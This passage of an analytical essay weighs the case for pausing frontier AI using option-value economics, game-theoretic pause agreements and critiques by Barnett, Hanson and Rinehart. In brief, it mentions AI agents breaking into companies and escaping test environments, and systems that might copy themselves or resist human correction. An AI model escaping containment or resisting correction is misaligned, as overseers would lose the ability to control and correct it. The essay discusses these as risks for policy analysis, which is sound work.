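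The governments in Gan's scenario also underestimate the danger, putting the chance of catastrophe in a race at 40 percent when the scenario implies 80 percent. At 80 percent, a country that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than race, so its threat to restart would deter nobody. The threat becomes credible only after safety research makes a race more survivable, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is instead 28 percent, the countries gain too little from cooperating, and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any of these dates.

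### The American lead and what it buys

How long the United States could wait on its own depends on its lead over China. The AI Futures Project estimates that China trails by 4 to 8 months while both countries keep developing AI, and that it would need 12 months to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses both figures for an unnamed leader and follower. They are forecasters' judgements rather than measurements, and the 12-month figure is harder to check because it depends on how much the follower's progress relies on the leader.

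For the follower to catch up in 12 months, diffusion would have to supply 94 percent of its progress if the lead is 4 months and 58 percent if it is 8. A follower six months behind that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the baseline cost of inspection. Better security against theft would lengthen the catch-up time, to about 15 months if it halved diffusion.

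Some people think rivalry makes pausing alone futile. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong forum post, sums up their argument as "if we don't build it, then they will". It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". Niall Ferguson wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June 2026 that there was little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the superpowers.

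Gan's simulations partly support this view. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent, so the pause is far from futile. But this assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the takeoff. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it also completes the takeoff, the pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 percent. Safety rules can also backfire. The monthly risk ceiling lowered the leader's risk by ten points when Gan ignored the follower, but it raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent when the follower races, because the leader slows down late and the follower catches up while both have dangerous systems.

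The other conclusion is that coordination restores the option to wait. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. According to Fudenberg and Koh, he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both answers are consistent with each side being willing to stop if it could be sure that the other had stopped.

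In Gan's model, a mutual pause reduces risk more than a lone pause mainly because it can last longer. A 12-month mutual pause leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, hardly better than when the leader pauses alone, but a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7 percent chance. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it finishes, even the 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent chance. An agreement that covered only the pause would therefore miss much of the danger, which comes when development resumes.

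Gan notes that rivals have managed difficult agreements before, including American and Soviet limits on nuclear arms. Inspectors of AI would have to examine data centres and training records, and governments may fear that this would reveal military secrets, a risk his model leaves out. By counting chips, inspectors could also help stop the window from shrinking. It shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so if a pause also froze both countries' stock of chips, the follower would catch up no faster in the pause's third year than in its first.

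## Where the comparison with land and investment decisions fails

A landowner who leaves a forest standing this year can still clear it next year, and nobody else can clear it in the meantime. Frontier AI fits the assumptions of the forest and factory models badly:

| Assumption | Forest or factory | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | A government or firm decides alone | Several companies and countries can build, and some may not wait |
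| A known asset | The owner knows what she would be building, and past prices show how much its value moves | Nobody knows what the next system will be able to do, or how dangerous it will be |
| A stable status quo | The forest stays as it is | Existing AI systems and other threats remain dangerous during the wait |
| Information that arrives anyway | Prices and scientific findings come in whether or not the owner builds | Some evidence comes only from building or using stronger systems |
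| A clear moment of commitment | The firm signs the contract or the bulldozers arrive | Capability rises through many small steps |

Economists have modelled rivals, existing dangers and learning by doing, and each changes how long it is worth waiting. The other two mismatches are harder to model. The land models also assume that waiting is easy to undo, but a pause in AI development may not be.

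### An investment model applied to AI research

Gries and Naudé (2022) made an early attempt to apply the investment model to AI in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*. They imagine a firm or government agency that spends a fixed amount each year trying to develop AGI. At any moment it can launch what it has, continue its research or give up. The profit it would make from a launch changes suddenly at unpredictable times. It rises after a breakthrough, such as the advances in deep learning in 2006, and falls after a backlash. In 1973, for example, the Lighthill Report told the British government that AI had not delivered the major impact its researchers had promised, and investment collapsed.

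The firm should launch once the yearly profit reaches

Y* = β / (β − 1) × k × I

where I is everything it has spent so far, with interest, and k is the interest rate minus the growth in profit it expects after the launch. Multiplying k by I gives the profit that would just repay the spending. The firm holds out for more than that, because β is greater than 1 and the first term therefore exceeds 1. How much more depends on how often the jumps come and how large they are.

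Gries and Naudé call the effect of more frequent or larger jumps "generally ambiguous". If breakthroughs outweigh backlashes by enough, the firm launches sooner. They conclude that developing AGI would take too long and cost too much for most private entrepreneurs, so the builder would probably be a government or a very large company, such as Google or Alibaba. They hoped that having so few builders would make an arms race easier to avoid. Frontier development is now concentrated in a few companies, but they are racing each other.

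In the formula, the more the firm has already spent, the more profit it demands before launching, which is odd because that money is gone whether it launches or not. Real managers who have spent billions are more likely to feel pressure to launch early.

The largest omission from Gries and Naudé's model is catastrophe. They mention in their introduction that AGI could wipe out humanity, but the firm in their model cares only about profit, and the worst that can happen to it is a fall in profit. They also assume that the firm lives forever, which rules out an absorbing state such as extinction. Their model can therefore help explain when a company would want to launch, but not when a launch would be good for everyone else. They recognize part of this problem when they write that a firm with good market prospects may launch a prototype that is "perhaps subject to safety risks".

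### A pause that might never end

Matthew Barnett, a frequent critic of pausing AI, argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a temporary halt could easily become a lasting one. Some past moratoria ended quickly, including the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974 and the 2014 halt to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Others lasted or led to longer-term restrictions. Countries that stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground in 1958 made the ban a treaty in 1963, and moratoria on human cloning remain in force. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for three months, then made the suspension part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

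Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years through laws with no fixed end date. He expects a pause to be extended by default. If an AI system might hide its intentions, developers may never be able to prove that it is safe, so a government that demanded proof might never end the pause. The government might also fear that a compute overhang would cause a jump in capability when the pause ended. A long pause could also lead to a loss of skills, because engineers would move to other work and young people would not train for the field.

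The two-period example can show how much this matters. Building now is worth 50, and waiting for the half-reliable test is worth 66.5. Suppose the pause has a chance *s* of becoming permanent, in which case the system is never built and the outcome is worth 0. Waiting is then worth

(1 − s) × 66.5

which drops below 50 once *s* exceeds about 25 percent. If a catastrophe costs 800 instead of 400, building now is worth only 10 and waiting is worth 47.5, so the limit rises to 79 percent. People who think a catastrophe would be very bad can therefore accept a high risk that the pause never ends.

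Barnett's range extends both above and below the 25 percent limit, but he was estimating whether society would impose long restrictions at all, not the chance that a particular pause becomes permanent. A delay of more than ten years may also be far from permanent, and people can repeal a law as long as they survive, whereas extinction is irreversible.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a stronger historical claim in *This time is always different*. He says that outside forces have unblocked big changes that people had blocked, but that no committee able to wait until a change looked good has then allowed it. Drug regulators are a partial counterexample. They keep each new medicine off the market until the evidence satisfies them, and approve many every year. But no single medicine is as large a change as Hanson has in mind. And drug companies keep applying because they know what evidence the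 regulator wants, while nobody has yet written an equivalent standard for frontier AI.

Barnett's other argument partly undercuts his first. He notes that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even a ban that made hardware eleven times as expensive might hold back its users for only a decade. Better algorithms would make the ban even harder to enforce. He concludes that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, which could do lasting damage to political culture even after the pause ended. One reader replied that governments would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarianism. That seems likely, because a rule that gets harder to enforce every year is more likely to collapse than to last forever. The danger would then come from a disorderly restart.

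An end date alone would not solve the problem, since Germany's moratorium had one. It would help more to agree beforehand on what evidence would end the pause, and to keep engineers employed on safety work, as Anthropic did when it delayed training in November. OpenAI's early restart in August suggests that companies may be more prone to restart too soon than to pause too long.

### Should lawmakers be the ones to wait?

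If a pause is hard to undo, so are other laws, and the option-value argument can then support leaving AI unregulated. In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold a real option of their own, since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. When considering a new rule, they should therefore count the flexibility they would give up by passing it. Rinehart adds that officials can already use more than 500 AI-related federal regulations, standards and other documents, as well as consumer protection law and the courts.

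Hanson used the same reasoning earlier. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he told interviewers in 2019 that it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, partly because people would know more later. In 2023 he asked why anyone would design controls "before we know much about those failure modes", and Reason (2023) quoted the passage in defence of OpenAI's trial and error.

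Rinehart's argument requires laws to be harder to reverse than delays, although he never says so directly. The economics of pollution partly supports him. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". If a government orders power stations to install filters and the pollution turns out to be harmless, the stations can't recover the money they spent, which is a reason to wait. But pollution can also do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early.

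In Pindyck's basic model, society can pay a one-time cost to end emissions for good. The estimated harm from pollution drifts up and down at random, and people watch it as time passes. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would have society act once the expected benefit equals the cost. Pindyck finds that it should wait until the benefit is larger by a factor of

γ / (γ − 1)

where γ depends on the discount rate and on how much the estimate fluctuates. With a 4 percent discount rate and no upward or downward trend in the harm, the benefit has to be 1.4 times the cost if the estimate typically moves by 10 percent a year, twice the cost if it moves by 20 percent, and 3.7 times if it moves by 40 percent. So the less settled the evidence, the longer lawmakers should hold off. The economist Charles Sims reports that this effect of policy costs and political inflexibility is often larger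 than the effect of irreversible environmental damage.

The model fits some AI harms fairly well. If a chatbot gives bad financial advice, the losses are limited and courts can order compensation, while a badly written law might bind a whole industry for decades. In cases like these, Rinehart is probably right that lawmakers should wait for problems to appear before legislating.

The comparison fits loss of control badly. In Pindyck's basic model, harm grows smoothly with the stock of pollution, and society can end emissions at any date. A legislature that waits while companies continue to build doesn't preserve its options in that way, because it will have nothing left to decide if the companies lose control of a system. It is like a government in the land model that postpones its decision about the forest while somebody else cuts it down.

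Rinehart answers that "detection is more important than prevention" for existential risks. But someone has to build detection systems before the danger appears, and that usually takes a law or a budget. Rules that require companies to report incidents or admit inspectors give lawmakers information and are easy to repeal, so his reasoning supports passing such rules early. His answer also depends on the warning coming in time for people to act.

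The evidence has also changed since 2023, when Hanson complained that nobody knew how AI systems would fail. By the autumn of 2026, lawmakers could read detailed accounts of agents breaking into other companies and escaping from test environments. Someone who advised waiting for such information should now be able to say whether it is enough and, if not, what would be. Neither Rinehart nor Hanson gives legislators a rule for deciding when to stop waiting.

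### The Industrial Revolution

A common objection to the option-value argument is that it would have stopped progress long ago. In a February 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett listed reasons why members of the effective altruism movement might prefer safety to speed. One was that AI is a large change to the world, so delaying it preserves option value. He objected that the same rule would have favoured delaying the Industrial Revolution.

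A forum member named emre kaplan argued that the changes AI brings will very likely be irreversible and that people are still learning about AI, so more time before training the most powerful systems makes it less likely that humanity gets stuck with a poor outcome. To kaplan, a 2 percent better chance of an excellent future seemed far more important than reaching that future ten years sooner. Barnett replied that every action is irreversible in some sense and that large changes are generally harder to reverse than small ones. He thought the argument therefore amounted to a case for delaying all large changes, which would have held up much social, material and moral progress.

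Another member, Michael_PJ, accepted the comparison but questioned the conclusion, arguing that people in the eighteenth century could not have used what they learned from delaying industrialisation, but that if they could have, delay might have been the right choice. We know that industrialisation went well overall, but nobody knew that beforehand.

Barnett is right that size alone is a poor reason to delay anything, but the two-period example doesn't treat it as one. In that example, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of an irrecoverable loss is high enough, people can learn something during the wait and act on it, and the delay doesn't do too much harm. An early factory could fail or its boiler could explode, but it could not kill everyone, and people could rebuild or go back to older methods. Delay would also have left most people in severe poverty for longer.

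Several features would distinguish AI from steam power. An AI system can copy itself and take actions its operators didn't intend, and a capable one might try to stop people from correcting it. The break-ins of 2026 are modest evidence of self-copying and unintended actions. They don't show that a system could permanently defeat human control, which is the feature that matters most.

In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* (2026), Barnett gives two further reasons to doubt the difference. He first compares pausing AI with pausing electricity in 1880. If AI can replace human labour, it will eventually drive most economic growth, so stopping it would stop almost all progress. This makes delay more harmful, but in the example, waiting for the half-reliable test is still better than building now unless the delay destroys more than about 29 percent of the value of everything that follows. A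 year's delay almost certainly would not destroy that much, though a permanent halt could. One reader expected growth to rise above 5 percent a year even if AI stopped improving in 2027, because companies would keep finding uses for existing systems, including in robots. Barnett was very sceptical.

His second reason rests on an analogy with agriculture. It destroyed whole hunter-gatherer cultures, he writes, and to them it was the end of the world, but people now see that the world was larger than one tribe. He thinks it is also larger than the human species, and that future AI beings will live lives that matter. On this view, replacing humanity with AI might not be an absorbing state of zero value, so the expected loss from building early is smaller.

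But a hunter-gatherer who foresaw the future would still have had good reason to want more time. It is also uncertain whether AI successors would lead valuable lives, and a wrong guess could not be corrected. Someone who finds Barnett's view plausible but unproven has a reason to wait and find out whether AI systems have experiences. Barnett does not dismiss the human loss. In 2024 he wrote that he would probably not accept a 40-percentage-point rise in the chance of human extinction to cure ageing.

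Hanson bases his version of the complaint on the historical record. He notes that most large changes were unprecedented in some way, that opponents always found reasons to call them exceptional, and that regions that blocked them usually did badly. He therefore wants concrete reasons to think AI is worse than usual. That is a fair demand, but the record is less informative than it looks. No surviving record could include a technology that killed everyone. And regions that blocked a technology fell behind others that adopted it, but no region would pull ahead during a worldwide pause.

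### Deciding without agreed probabilities

An investor who considers building a copper mine can look up decades of copper prices and estimate how much they move. Pindyck's factor depends heavily on that estimate. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophe, and estimates of its probability from researchers and forecasters run from about 5 to 75 percent.

People can still use the model without agreeing on a figure, by working out where the best choice changes. Keep the earlier assumptions, so that a catastrophe costs 400, delay costs 5 percent, and the test catches half of dangerous systems:

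| Chance of catastrophe | Value of building now | Value of waiting for the test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 97.5 | 93.6 | Build now |
| 2.3 percent | 88.4 | 88.4 | Either |
| 10 percent | 50 | 66.5 | Wait |
| 30 percent | −50 | 9.5 | Wait |
| 50 percent | −150 | −47.5 | Don't build on this test |

Someone who puts the risk at 3 percent and someone who puts it at 30 percent should both wait. They would disagree later about how good a test result has to be, but they don't need to settle that now. Even someone who puts the risk at 50 percent and doesn't trust this test would accept waiting now. Only people who put the risk below about 2.3 percent should want to build immediately.

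These limits depend on how bad a catastrophe would be. If it would mean a loss of 4,000, waiting for this test is best when the probability of catastrophe is between about 0.24 and 4.8 percent, and someone who puts it at 10 percent would not accept the test as enough reason to build. Much of the argument about probabilities is therefore also about how bad the outcome would be.

Disagreement can even make waiting more valuable. Suppose one group of experts tells a government that the risk is 1 percent, another says it is 50 percent, and the government finds them equally credible. The average is 25.5 percent, at which building now is worth −27.5. If research during a one-period wait would show which group is right, the government could build only if the risk turned out to be 1 percent, and waiting would be worth 45. An expert dispute that evidence can settle is therefore a strong reason to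 gather the evidence. If no research could settle it, waiting would be worth nothing here.

Barnett, by contrast, writes in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (2026) that only short-term consequences are predictable with any reliability, so governments should be very reluctant to harm people alive today for speculative benefits in the far future. This is a good objection to delaying AI because of its effects in a billion years. It has less force if the feared catastrophe would happen within a few decades, because its victims would include people alive now. The question then is how likely that catastrophe is.

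The investor can also insure against a fall in prices or spread her money among many projects, but insurance against extinction would be useless because nobody would be left to collect it.

### No single step commits anyone

A firm building a factory knows when it commits, because it signs a contract. Developers of frontier AI train a slightly stronger model, give it slightly more access, and repeat this a few months later. Each step seems small and reversible, and it is unclear which one removes the option to stop.

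Suppose that each of 20 steps removes 5 percent of whatever ability society still has to stop and wait for a test. In the two-period example, that ability is worth 16.5, the difference between waiting and building now. The first step destroys about 0.8 of that value. If each step also brings an immediate benefit of 0.4, the first step is a small mistake that a developer who looks only at immediate effects will never notice. Together, the 20 steps bring 8 and destroy 10.6. But from the sixteenth step onward, continuing is the right choice even for someone who counts the lost ability to stop, because so little of it is left that each further step destroys less than 0.4.

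In this example, caution is most valuable at the beginning, when the danger is least visible. Caution instead becomes more valuable with each safe step if the ability to stop disappears all at once, when a system first becomes able to resist correction. If each of the 20 steps is equally likely to be that one, the first has a 5 percent chance of ending control. After ten safe steps, the chance on the next is 10 percent, and it keeps rising. Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth.

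Narain and colleagues define the irreversibility effect for choices of degree, such as how much land to develop, so the theory doesn't require a single moment of commitment. The effect holds if the prospect of better information moves the best first choice closer to the level that leaves the most later choices open, or at least no further from it. For land, that level is no development, but for AI it is less obvious. If a complete stop might become permanent, slow progress could leave more choices open, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable speed limit would suit the problem better than a halt.

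The steps in AI development also differ greatly in how reversible they are. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on whether the effects would fade once people stopped causing them and whether people could deliberately undo them. A company can withdraw a chatbot, and most of its effects will fade. If the company publishes the model's weights, it can never collect all the copies. Letting AI agents run the company's own research is somewhere in between, because staff could take the work back at first but might lose the ability to do so after a few years. A regulator who can't identify the decisive step in capability could still put the strictest conditions on the steps that are hardest to undo.

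### Which objections change the answer

| Objection | Effect on the case for waiting | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| People would learn nothing and make nothing safer during the wait | Defeats it | Whenever it is true, unless the risk is so high that not building is best |
| Delaying every large change would have stopped the Industrial Revolution | Defeats the general rule, but not the calculation | When the only reason for delay is the size of the change |
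| A pause may never end | Reverses it | In the example, if the chance of a permanent pause is above 25 percent, or 79 percent if a catastrophe is twice as bad |
| Lawmakers should keep their own option open | Reverses it for regulation | When people can repair the harm but not easily repeal the law |
| Rivals may build first, or standing still may be dangerous | Can reverse it | When the added danger outweighs what people learn or make safer |
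| Nobody agrees on the probability of catastrophe | Makes it imprecise | For estimates between about 2 and 33 percent in the example; below that, it favours building now |
| Development proceeds by small steps | Makes it imprecise | It blurs the date on which to stop, but not the reason for stopping |

Disagreement over probabilities is the hardest objection to classify. Among people whose estimates fall inside the range, it affects only how strict the later test should be, but someone at 0.5 percent and someone at 20 percent will disagree about whether to wait at all, and refining the option-value model cannot settle that.
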